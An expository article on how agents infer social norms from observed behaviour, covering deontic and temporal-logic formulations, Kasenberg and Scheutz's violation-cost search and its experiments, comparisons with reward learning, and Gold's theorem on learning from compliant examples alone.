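# Inferring norms from demonstrations, sanctions and violations

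## What a norm learner observes and what it must find

Norm inference, which computer scientists also call norm identification or norm mining, is the task of working out a community's rules from the behaviour of its members. The learner may be a person in a foreign country, a robot in a nursing home or a program that joins a network of other programs. It observes what members do and how bystanders react, and from this it must find which conduct the community treats as obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

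Newcomers often have to infer norms because people seldom state them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) points out that signs are rare and that spoken instruction in norms may be rarer still. A visitor to a cafeteria, for example, looks to see whether people return their own dishes. For software agents, *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) lists difficulties such as limited bandwidth, norms that nobody has made explicit, the lack of a shared vocabulary, malicious informants, and norms that change over time. *Internal agent architecture for norm identification* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues) describes an early agent that infers the norm for using a park without being told it.

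The inferring agent is the learner, and the agents it watches are demonstrators, whether or not they mean to teach anything.

### Obligation, prohibition, permission

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. The demand distinguishes a norm from a habit. Queuing at a counter is a norm because people insist that others do it, while putting milk in coffee is only a habit, however many people do it. Much of the difficulty in learning norms arises because a learner can see what people do far more easily than what they demand of one another.

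Deontic logic, the logic of duty, writes O p for "p is obligatory", F p for "p is forbidden" and P p for "p is permitted". One of the three is enough to define the others. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the usual equivalences: to forbid p is to oblige its absence (F p ↔ O ¬p), and to permit p is to have no obligation to refrain from it (P p ↔ ¬O ¬p). A norm may also be conditional. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory if q holds. (The letter F has a different meaning in the temporal logic below; from there on it has only that meaning.)

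A violation is behaviour that breaks a norm, whether or not anyone reacts. A sanction is an observable reaction that penalises the behaviour or expresses disapproval of it, such as a shout or a fine. One often occurs without the other. Cranefield and colleagues allow for violations that nobody notices or punishes, and for people who punish out of malice or because of some private value. They also assume that an onlooker can recognise a sanction but cannot tell which norm lies behind it. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm, since a community might uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone.

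### Three routes from a to d

A learner needs a model of the world in which the demonstrators act, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A labelled MDP adds a set of atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, and a function L that tags each state with the propositions true in it. Ordinary MDPs also contain a reward function, but Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, omit it because their learner looks for a norm instead. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through, and a demonstration is an observed trajectory that the learner presumes to be wholly or mostly compliant.

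A small case will serve for most of what follows. Travellers want to get from a to d. They can go through b, through c or through e:

- a → b → d
- a → c → d
- a → e → d

The places are the states and the roads are the actions. Each road always leads to the same place, so only the travellers' choices are random. Each state has one label, its own name. If no norm holds, travellers take each route with probability 1/3. The norm "never b" does hold, but the learner does not know this. A traveller who complies with it picks c or e, each with probability 1/2.

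The map includes a third route, through e, so that a journey can distinguish "never b" from "go through c". A trip through e complies with the first norm and breaks the second. Cranefield and colleagues draw a similar graph with only two routes, through b or through c, and note that a ban on going from a to b then has precisely the same effect as an order to go from a to c, so no journey could distinguish them. Some pairs of norms remain indistinguishable even with e on the map. The only road into b starts at a, so "never b" and "never go from a straight to b" agree on every possible journey here, and would differ only on a map with a second road into b. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited evidence of the available kind would single out the true norm.

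### Norms as temporal formulas

Many norms concern the order of events, which a list of forbidden states cannot capture. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of labels, one set of true propositions per time step. Besides "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has four main temporal operators. At a given step:

- X φ holds if φ holds at the next step.
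- F φ holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.

F and G can both be defined using U, since F φ is the same as "true U φ", and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ. The norms below are adapted from examples in work by Malle and colleagues, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), and *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018).

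| Operator | Everyday norm | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| G, always | Stay off the epoxy floor | G ¬epoxy |
| F, eventually | Carry your dishes back | F dishesReturned |
| X, next | After the kitchen, go straight to the meeting room | G(kitchen → X meetingRoom) |
| U, until | Do not talk until the other person has stopped speaking | G(¬talk U ¬speaking) |

A prohibition therefore has the form G ¬p, and the norm of the three routes is G ¬b. The negation must come after the G. Tumova and colleagues print ¬G epoxy for a robot that should avoid the epoxy floor, but this formula rules out only staying on that floor forever. A conditional obligation usually has the form G(p → F q), which means that whenever p happens, q must follow at some point. For example, a robot that finds a dirty cup must eventually take it to the kitchen. The until formula φ U ψ also requires ψ to come true eventually, so a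 polite listener breaks the norm in the table if the speaker never stops.

LTL has no operator for permission. A formula excludes the sequences that do not satisfy it, but "you may go through e" excludes none. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) therefore use no deontic operators and treat every formula on an agent's list of norms as obligatory. Conduct that no formula excludes then counts as permitted, whether the community has expressly allowed it or never considered it. A permission that makes an exception to a prohibition can still change the prohibition's formula. If ambulances may pass through b, the rule becomes G(¬ambulance → ¬b).

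Standard LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, but every observation is finite, so a learner can never see F p conclusively violated or G p conclusively satisfied. Cranefield and colleagues avoid the problem by treating arrival at the destination as the end of the sequence, so a traveller who has not passed through a required place by then has violated the norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) keep infinite sequences and measure compliance by a violation cost, the smallest discounted number of time steps that one must remove from a trajectory for it to satisfy the norm.

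### Four kinds of evidence

The learner has trajectories, some with reactions attached, and a set of candidate norms, which are the norms it considers possible. Its observations fall into four kinds.

1. Compliant behaviour shows which candidate norms the demonstrators could be following: a trip through c counts against "always go through e". Obedience to a prohibition leaves only an absence to observe, so the learner can make something of the empty road through b only if it knows that b was on the way.
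2. Violations that nobody punishes count against a norm, or else show that people follow it loosely or enforce it laxly. To a learner that does not yet suspect "never b", a quiet trip through b looks like any other journey.
3. Punished violations bring out the prohibitions that obedience hides, and they point to a moment at which something went wrong. A shout at a traveller in b fits "never b", but also "never go from a to b" and a personal grudge.
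4. Choices made when norms conflict show which norm the community puts first. If travellers must also reach d by noon, and only the road through b is fast enough, then one who goes through c and arrives late has put "never b" above punctuality.

By Kasenberg and Scheutz's (2018) definition, two norms conflict when φ and ψ are each obligatory but are not possible together.

Systems differ in how much of this evidence they use. The basic method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) infers norms from behaviour that it assumes is always compliant. Savarimuthu and his co-workers' methods need sanctions, so they can infer little in a community where violations are rare. Cranefield and colleagues combine the two sources by calculating how probable each observed path, and each reaction to it, would be under each candidate norm.

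*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) distinguishes two roles of sanctions. They give an observer evidence that a norm exists, and they give those subject to the norm a motive to comply. The agents in the paper's experiments learn norms from one another without sanctions.

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence differently. They include explicit instruction, which is excluded when the task is to learn unwritten rules, and they consider the consequences of behaviour separately. If people forgo a more attractive option, as they do when they wait in line for ice cream, the sacrifice suggests a norm. Malle and colleagues are doubtful about learning norms by observation alone. People are rarely praised for doing what a norm requires, so approval reveals few obligations. Disapproval is rarest in well-behaved communities, which are where one would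 want to train an artificial learner.

### Why learn norms and not only rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older way to learn from demonstrations, looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a sensible way to collect reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, so a learner could simply learn a large penalty for b. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue for learning a formula instead, because people may find a reward function hard to understand and correct, some moral and social goals may involve timing too complex for a reward to represent, and a learned formula can apply to new problems.

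The argument from time is the weakest of these, at least as a claim about what rewards can express. For example, a home-care robot might have to give medicine only after breakfast. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this rule if the state does not record whether the person has eaten, but it can once that fact is added. The same approach works more generally because every LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states that reads the labels one by one and keeps track of what matters for the formula. Planners run the automaton alongside the MDP and use pairs (s, q) as their states, where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton. A reward over these pairs can encourage or penalise many patterns that a reward over s alone cannot. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could model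 both of the norms they tested, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster.

This reply helps a learner less than it helps someone who already knows the norm, because the learner does not know which memory to add. It would have to discover that breakfast matters to medicine, and by then it would have found most of the norm. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take the case against rewards further. They cite work according to which no scalar reward, meaning a single number per step, can express some common goals. They also keep an agent's mission, expressed as a reward, separate from its norms, expressed in a deontic logic. In their own example, a care robot has to give medicine after breakfast except on fasting days, and may let the person linger over her coffee. They call the design of a reward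 for all this "full of pitfalls", which is a fair complaint about difficulty but does not show that the task is impossible.

Transfer to new settings also depends on the labels rather than on logic. A penalty attached to one particular crossroads is useless in the next town, but a penalty attached to the label b works wherever something carries that label, just as G ¬b does.

Legibility seems to deserve more weight. Malle and colleagues object that agents which learn only how to behave cannot express what they have learned, except that some action is best in this context, and cannot recognise a conflict between norms. Suppose a learner has merged a penalty for b and a penalty for lateness into one score. It may still choose the right route, but it cannot explain to a passenger that it was late because it would not go through b. A learner with two explicit norms can give that explanation,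 and the passenger can correct one norm without changing the other.

### Written norms and learned ones

In most systems that obey norms, a designer writes the norms down, so the system doesn't have to infer them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give a simulated cleaning robot four formulas (keep the rooms clean, avoid damage, let no human come to harm, do not interrupt) and choose a number by hand for the importance of each. Makarova and Abbas also start from a supplied constraint. Some tools make norms easier to write. Tumova and colleagues describe systems that translate structured English into LTL, and more recent ones that use large language models to translate ordinary sentences.

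A designer who writes an agent's norms in advance knows exactly which norms it has. But Alcaraz notes that one such design scales badly because its predefined norms require so much expert knowledge. Designers can also write down only the rules they know, which may not be the ones in force in an unfamiliar community. Malle and colleagues propose a hybrid, in which an agent starts with some given norms and revises them through instruction, observation and the reactions of the people around it.

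Even when norms are learned, a designer still chooses the propositions and the candidate norms. Cranefield and colleagues limit their learner to six patterns, which either require or forbid visiting a given place, going to one place immediately after another, or eventually reaching one place after visiting another. The learner can represent "never visit b" but not "never visit b on a Sunday", which it would have to treat as one of the six patterns or as no norm at all.

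## Temporal formulas that explain observed behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 method searches the formulas of LTL, rather than just six patterns, for one that explains a set of demonstrations. The learner knows the MDP, including every transition probability, and has a few finite trajectories. It gets no examples of forbidden behaviour, and there are no sanctions.

The formula G ⊤ ("always true") fits every trajectory, so fit alone is too weak a criterion. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore look for a formula that the demonstrators satisfy and that an agent acting at random in the same MDP would not. They also want the formula to be short, measured by its number of symbols, so G ¬b has length 3.

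### Counting the steps that went wrong

The simplest score, whether each trajectory satisfies the formula, would ignore how often the agent violates it. Under G ¬b, an agent that enters b once and one that stays there forever would both fail. Chance can also make it impossible for an agent to satisfy the formula, even if it does everything right. In both of Kasenberg and Scheutz's experiments, the demonstrators break their own norm on most steps, so a yes-or-no test could not distinguish them from agents acting at random.

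For a trajectory τ and a formula φ, the violation cost instead counts the steps to strike out:

Viol(τ, φ) = min { Σ γ^t over all t in N : τ∖N satisfies φ }

Here N is a set of time steps, τ∖N is the trajectory without them, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a traveller on a larger map is in b at steps 2 and 3, counting from 0. The smallest set of steps whose removal satisfies G ¬b is {2, 3}, so the cost is 0.9² + 0.9³ = 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. If the traveller is in b only at step 2, the cost is 0.81. If the traveller arrives at step 2 and never leaves, it is 8.1. The maximum cost for any trajectory is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which applies when every step must be removed.

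### From a formula to a score

To score a candidate norm, the learner goes through five steps.

1. It translates the formula into an automaton. For G ¬b two states are enough, "unbroken" and "broken". Reading the label b moves the automaton from unbroken to broken, and there is no way back.
2. It combines the automaton with the MDP into pairs (s, q), as planners do.
3. It adds a second choice to every move. When the agent arrives somewhere, the automaton either reads the label (keep) or ignores it and stays as it was (skip). Skipping costs 1. A dummy state before the start lets the agent skip step 0 as well.
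4. It computes the expected cost of a policy π by value iteration, which means repeating the update below until the values settle.
5. It does the same for a policy that picks every action at random, and subtracts the result from the demonstrators' cost.

The update in the fourth step is

V(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · min { 1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′) }

where q′ is the automaton state after reading the label of s′. The minimum picks the cheaper of skipping and keeping. Some pairs leave the automaton no way of ever accepting the sequence, and the method fixes their value at the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Without that rule keeping would always be free and every cost would come out as zero.

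The value for the map with three routes can be calculated by hand, assuming that γ is 0.9 and that travellers who reach d stay there. A random traveller at a goes to b, c or e with probability 1/3 each, and c and e carry no penalty. On arrival in b, skipping carries a penalty of 1 and nothing afterwards, while keeping permanently breaks the automaton and carries a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent therefore skips, so the value at a is 1/3. The dummy step discounts this once more, to 0.3.

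A trip through c or e therefore scores 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and a trip through b scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Lower scores are better. If ten travellers split evenly between c and e, G ¬b scores −3 in total. The false candidate G ¬c scores 5 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is worse than the score of 0 for "always true".

### What happened, and what the demonstrator was trying to do

A learner never sees an infinite trajectory, so it must assume something about what happens after the last observed step. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume the demonstrator acts at random from then on. They admit this is probably false, but a learner that assumed continued compliance would count unobserved obedience in favour of every candidate norm.

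They then offer two ways of scoring the demonstrations. The state-based objective uses only the states the demonstrator passed through. For each demonstration, the learner finds the lowest-cost way of keeping and skipping steps, adds the cost of the random continuation and subtracts the cost of the random policy. The ten travellers were scored this way.

The action-based objective evaluates the demonstrator's choices. For each pair of place and automaton state, the learner records which actions the demonstrator took. It then computes the expected cost of an agent that chooses with equal probability among those actions, or among all available actions if the pair never appeared in the demonstrations. This cost depends on the transition probabilities, not on the outcomes the demonstrator happened to get. The two objectives agree on the three routes because each road always leads to the same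 place, but they disagree where actions often fail.

### The search and its two test worlds

Kasenberg and Scheutz search for formulas with genetic programming, which treats each formula as a tree of symbols. The program keeps a population of 100 trees, swapping branches between the better ones and making random changes over 50 generations. They ran it 20 times with each objective in each world, restricted it to formulas that begin with G, and gave it three ten-step demonstrations. Each run returns the set of Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning those for which no other formula in the run does at least as well on both score and length and better on one of them.

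SlimChance, the smaller world, has a good state, a bad state and two actions. Not trying always leads to the bad state. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one. The norm is G good, which has almost no chance of being satisfied, and a demonstrator who aims to satisfy it tries at every step. The chance of at least one success in thirty tries is about one in four, and the demonstrations happened to contain one success.

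With the state-based objective, 18 of the 20 runs returned G ⊥, "always false", and only two returned G good. The two formulas tie on score and length. States are of little help here because a demonstrator who tries and one who does not will pass through nearly the same ones. Nothing can satisfy G ⊥, so by the definitions the demonstrator and the random policy should both incur the maximum cost, and its score should be zero. The paper instead reports −0.314 for both formulas and does not explain the figure.

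With the action-based objective, all 20 runs included the true formula, G good, in their final set. The demonstrator always tries, and an agent that always tries reaches the good state on one step in 100, against one in 200 for the random policy. This difference is tiny, but it adds up over an endless future. In five runs the set also contained G(good ∨ X good), "never two bad steps in a row", which fit better, scoring −0.94 against −0.46 for the true formula. Under the longer formula each success saves two steps from being struck out instead of one, which is presumably why the score doubles. The true formula stayed in the set in those runs because it is shorter, so a designer who cared more about fit than brevity would have picked a wrong formula.

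In CleaningWorld, a robot with three units of battery charge has to clean a room with five units of dirt. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of charge. The robot can also dock, wait and undock, but it can't act once its battery is flat. The world has 77 states and no chance events, so the three demonstrations are identical and the learner effectively has only one. The demonstrator's norm is G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", although the demonstrator vacuums on only four of the ten steps and spends the other six on recharging.

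| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs that kept it (state / action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 / 20 |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 / 20 |
| G((X roomClean) ∨ vacuum) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2 / 2 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean), the true norm | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 / 0 |

(The state-based scores are sums over three demonstrations, so one cannot compare them with the action-based ones.)

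The search generated the true formula under both objectives but discarded it because G F roomClean is shorter and scores better. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas describe the robot better than its actual norm does, since they lead to the same trajectories. That is a fair reply for this room, but if the room had a broom in it, the formulas would allow different behaviour, because only the true norm requires vacuuming.

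The demonstrations also end with one unit of dirt left, so the learner never sees a clean room, and every step it sees counts as a violation of G roomClean. The formula's good score must come from what the learner assumes about the future. A robot that acts at random from a nearly clean room with a charged battery has some chance of finishing the job, while one that acts at random from the beginning will probably run its battery flat and then violate the formula for ever.

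### What the method takes for granted

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires that the learner know the transition probabilities, that the demonstrator be able to see the whole state, and that no other agents be present. They list all three as limits to remove in later work. The third is awkward for a method of learning norms, because norms exist only in communities.

The method also looks for one norm at a time. Kasenberg (2018) explains in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* that the formulas in the final set are alternatives, and only one should be chosen. If travellers must avoid b and also reach d by noon, the search has to find a single formula that joins both rules with "and", but it is least likely to find long formulas. Kasenberg leaves learning several norms together, with a weight for each, to future work.

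Violation cost also measures badness by duration, so a robot that injures someone in one step has a lower violation cost than one that blocks a corridor for five. Discounting makes later violations count for less. With γ at 0.9, a visit to b at step 20 adds 0.12 to the violation cost, about a seventh of what a visit at step 2 adds, though few communities would think it a lesser offence. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) grades violations by margin for robot arms, using a temporal logic for continuous quantities that measures how much a trajectory satisfies a formula. Its learner is given the formulas and infers rewards from them, so it solves a different problem. A learner of formulas could use the same kind of grading, though it would suit a speed limit better than a rule about consent.

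Counting steps treats prohibitions and obligations very differently. Striking out the time spent in b repairs a violation of G ¬b ("never b"), but striking out steps cannot repair a violation of F c ("go through c at some point") once the traveller has reached d without passing c. On the map with three routes, the random policy has an expected cost of 0.3 under G ¬b and 5.4 under F c, so a single trip through c, which complies with both, scores −0.3 for the prohibition and −5.4 for the obligation. A learner that used these scores would favour the obligation until somebody took the road through e. The experiments avoided this comparison by considering only formulas that begin with G.

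The most doubtful assumption seems to be that random behaviour is the right contrast. People who follow no norm still don't move at random. If the road through b is merely muddy, travellers will avoid it, random agents will not, and the learner will infer a prohibition. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) replaces the random policy with policies that the learner has trained itself. The learner is given the reward for the task. A genetic search finds a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the learner's earlier attempts break as often as possible. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying this formula, its trajectories are added to the earlier attempts, and the search is repeated. If the reward already penalises mud, the learner's policies avoid b too, so a ban on b does not distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's attempts.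 In four simulated tasks, the method had the lowest violation scores of those compared, with rewards close to the demonstrators'. Cho and colleagues also transferred a learned constraint to a real robot that fits a peg into a shallow hole. The drawback is that the method returns to a yes-or-no test. A formula that even one demonstration breaks gets a score of zero, so a single lapse by a demonstrator rules out the true norm.

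*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how much the learned formula depends on which bad agents the good ones are contrasted with. Agents cross a slippery frozen lake, and the good ones reach campsite a and avoid the holes. When the bad agents tried only to reach the campsite, the program returned "avoid the holes", with a probability above 0.76. When some bad agents tried only to reach the campsite and others only to avoid the holes, it returned "no hole until the campsite", with the same threshold. The good agents had the same task both times. A learner of this kind finds what separates two groups, which may be only part of the norm that one of them follows.

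### Norms against rewards

A simple reward can express the norm in both SlimChance and CleaningWorld, so neither could show that learning formulas is better than learning rewards. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that norms unavoidably have a temporal dimension, which reward learning handles badly. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested this in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*.

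The main example is a robot that looks after a sick person. At each step the person consents to care with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot must give care if and only if the last signal was consent. The state records whether the person has just consented or just withdrawn consent, and whether the robot gave care on the previous step. In each of 500 trials, a demonstrator that followed the norm produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from them. In every trial, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, about as well as if it had chosen at random.

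Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to memory. The right action depends on the last signal, which the present state does not include on most steps. But the state does include the robot's last action, so the robot can follow the norm from the first signal onwards, without any other memory, by obeying a signal when there is one and otherwise repeating its last action.

The algorithm seems to have failed because its rewards depended only on the state. It had one feature for each of the six possible states, so it could not reward taking a particular action in a given state. In this world the next state consists of the robot's action and a fresh random signal, regardless of the current state. Any reward for states alone therefore makes the same action best everywhere, so the robot would be expected either always to give care or never to give it. Such a robot would be wrong about half the time,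 as the one in the experiment was. A reward that depended on both the state and the action could have expressed the norm.

The general argument still holds, because in other worlds the state may contain no such trace of the past, and the learner will have no basis for choosing which one to add. In Kasenberg and colleagues' method, the automaton adds the needed trace automatically for each candidate formula. They grant that a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, might do the same for reward learning, though its memory would be hard to interpret.

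They did not run norm inference on the consent problem. The norm has fifteen symbols, and they expected the search to take a long time. The experiment therefore shows that a reward learner failed, but not whether a norm learner would have succeeded.

Their other experiment reverses the roles and gives a norm learner a demonstrator that has no norm. The demonstrator moves around a 4 × 4 grid in which each cell has a random reward, and each move goes as intended with probability 0.8. After 30 trajectories, the learner inferred a set of norms about which cells to visit or avoid, then acted on each of them in turn. In many of the 50 trials, it earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. A norm can therefore be a good predictor of an agent that follows none. Kasenberg and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's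 behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

This result is encouraging for imitation but worrying for a newcomer who wants to know the rules. The learner inferred norms in 50 worlds that contained only preferences, and no one could have detected the mistake from its scores.

### Making the search faster

A run on CleaningWorld took about 5.3 hours with the state-based objective and a little over nine hours with the action-based one. Each run had 50 generations of 100 formulas, so the longer run took roughly 6.6 seconds per formula. The time for one round of updates grows with the square of the number of states, so a world of 770 states would take about a hundred times as long, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method intractable for much larger problems. The number of formulas also grows, by a factor of about seven for each extra symbol according to Roy and colleagues, so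 there would be tens of millions of times as many formulas with fifteen symbols as with five.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) scores each candidate specification by how probable it makes the demonstrations, and searches a large pool of candidates efficiently. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is faster than their own search but point out that it works only for rules that can be checked within a fixed number of steps, such as "never b in the next thirty steps" but not "never b". *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) stores the MDP, unrolled over time, in a compact decision diagram, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) explores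 classes of automata too large to list, and needs only a black-box planner and a black-box program that learns automata from labelled examples. Its tests still used only a small number of propositions.

Searching for automata directly also avoids translating formulas into automata, a step that can produce an enormous number of states. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) gives this as a reason not to use formulas at all. However, this approach loses some of the legibility that made formulas attractive.

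The most striking gains in speed come from programs that receive more information than demonstrations provide. Roy and colleagues use much the same methods as Kasenberg and Scheutz (an automaton, its product with the model, and value iteration) and found their formulas for the frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid, in about 2 to 24 seconds on a laptop. In the slowest case, their shortcuts left only 476 of 7,314 formulas to check. But their program receives complete policies, with the probability of every move, that someone has already sorted into good and bad.

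The learner in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples so far, constructs a trajectory on which two of them disagree, and asks a teacher whether that trajectory is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula and often many. For example, if a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before the next pickup, the teacher rejects the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery, which eliminates the weaker rule that every pickup must have a delivery at some later time. The learner identified all 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. Beyond the initial examples, it needed 6.2 questions on average when it could construct any sequence of events, and 2.5 when the sequence had to be feasible in a given environment. The teacher in these experiments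 was a simulation that never gave a wrong label. Kasenberg and Scheutz had proposed something similar in 2017, a learner that would invent new situations and ask the demonstrator to act in them.

Observers of real communities make mistakes, and may see a traveller in b who was in c. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for this by grouping each recorded trajectory with all those that differ from it in at most k details. The learner then looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one member of each group, apart from a tolerated share of errors. On traces with such mistakes, their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. It too needs labelled examples of both good and bad behaviour, and a newcomer who only watches law-abiding people has neither examples of bad behaviour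 nor labels.

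## Learning a rule from compliant examples alone

When a newcomer watches only law-abiding people, far too many rules fit what they do. Suppose the learner has seen one traveller go from a through c to d. "Always true" fits this trip, as it fits any other, and so does "first a, then c, then d", which allows only this trip. The norm in force, G ¬b ("never b"), is stricter than the first rule and looser than the second. However many compliant trips the learner sees, some formula allows exactly those trips.

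Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They also explain that a designer often can't collect violations, because that could mean letting a self-driving car hit pedestrians or a medical device injure patients. The learner therefore needs a criterion other than fit for choosing between rules.

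### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked which languages a learner could identify from correct sentences alone. In terms of norms, his premises are these:

- The learner sees an endless series of examples, all of them compliant.
- Every permitted course of conduct appears sooner or later, in any order and with any number of repetitions.
- After each example the learner names a norm. It succeeds if from some point on it always names the true one, even if it never knows that it has got there.
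- The same learner must succeed for every norm in the class and every order of examples.

Gold proved that no learner can be guaranteed to settle on the correct rule from compliant examples alone if the possible rules include every finite language and at least one infinite one. For example, a café's norm for free refills might be "at most n refills", for any number n, or "no limit". An opponent who picks the examples can show customers who take one refill or none until the learner names "at most one", then add customers who take two until it names "at most two", and keep raising the number this way. If the learner never names the limit being shown at some stage, it fails to learn that limit. If it always does, the examples include every number of refills, so the correct norm is "no limit", but the learner never stops changing its answer. LTL can express all of these norms, and Roy and colleagues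 note that Gold's result applies to LTL formulas over finite sequences as well as to finite automata.

The theorem does not apply to a finite set of candidate norms, such as Cranefield and colleagues' six patterns over a fixed list of places. Under Gold's premises, a learner can find the true norm in such a set by always naming a candidate that fits every example so far, with no other fitting candidate allowing strictly less. A candidate that wrongly forbids something is ruled out as soon as somebody does it, and since the set is finite, all such candidates are eventually ruled out. The remaining candidates allow at least as much as the true norm, so the strictest of them is the true norm or a rewording of it. If the candidates are "always true", G ¬b and "go through c", the learner names "go through c" until the first trip through e, and G ¬b from then on.

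That guarantee holds only if the true norm is among the candidates, somebody eventually does each permitted thing, and nobody ever breaks the norm. A single violation through b would leave this learner with "always true" permanently. Until someone takes the road through e, the learner cannot tell whether that road is forbidden or just unpopular.

In one respect, though, learning is harder under Gold's premises than in most real settings, because frequencies carry no information. For example, the chance that ten travellers without a norm all avoid b is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. A learner that knows how travellers choose can therefore treat ten travellers avoiding b as evidence of a norm against it.

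### The tightest rule of limited size

Roy and colleagues limit the size of a formula, measured by its number of distinct subformulas, so that the set of candidates is finite. Among the formulas within the limit that fit every example, their programs look for one such that no other allows only part of what it allows. The size limit is meant to exclude formulas that merely list the examples, and the search for a strict formula excludes "always true" whenever a stricter one is available.

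The search starts from the formula "always true". It uses a solver for propositional logic, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of true-or-false conditions together. The solver tries to find another formula that fits the examples and excludes at least one sequence that the current formula allows. If the new formula is strictly tighter, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the search generates a forbidden sequence to guide the solver and runs it again. The search stops when the solver finds no further formula.

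Roy and colleagues tested their two programs on twelve common LTL patterns, using 10,000 compliant ten-step sequences from each and a formula size limit of ten. The better program found a formula at least as strict as the true one in five cases, and the other did so in three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed something that the true one forbids. This criterion is lenient, because a formula that forbids far too much would also meet it. Two of the patterns, as written, exceed the size limit, so neither program could have returned them in that form. To save time, the better program also compared formulas only on sequences of up to eight steps, which removes the guarantee of tightness.

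There can be several tightest formulas, but the programs return only one. With a limit of three on the map of the three routes, both G ¬b and X X d ("be at d two steps from now") qualify, and neither is stricter than the other. X X d is true of every journey on the map because of how the roads are laid out, but a learner without a model of the world cannot know this. Something similar seems to have happened when Roy and colleagues applied their programs to a simulated drone. In one learned formula, a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll, which looks more like a fact about how the aircraft turns than a rule it follows.

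Choosing the limit also brings back Gold's difficulty. A limit that is too low excludes the true norm, and one that is high enough lets the tightest formula list the examples again.

### Templates and other priors

A designer who knows what norms usually look like can build this knowledge in as a prior, which gives every formula a probability before the learner has seen anything. Bayes' rule then combines it with the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if the formula were the norm:

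P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | φ) · P(φ)

Ankit Shah and colleagues took this approach in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). They used domain knowledge to restrict the formulas to certain templates, and explored these by random sampling. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), Cuellar, Siu and Shah borrowed the idea of templates to address the same problem for spatial rules about how to pack a box, such as "every orange touches another orange to the north or south".

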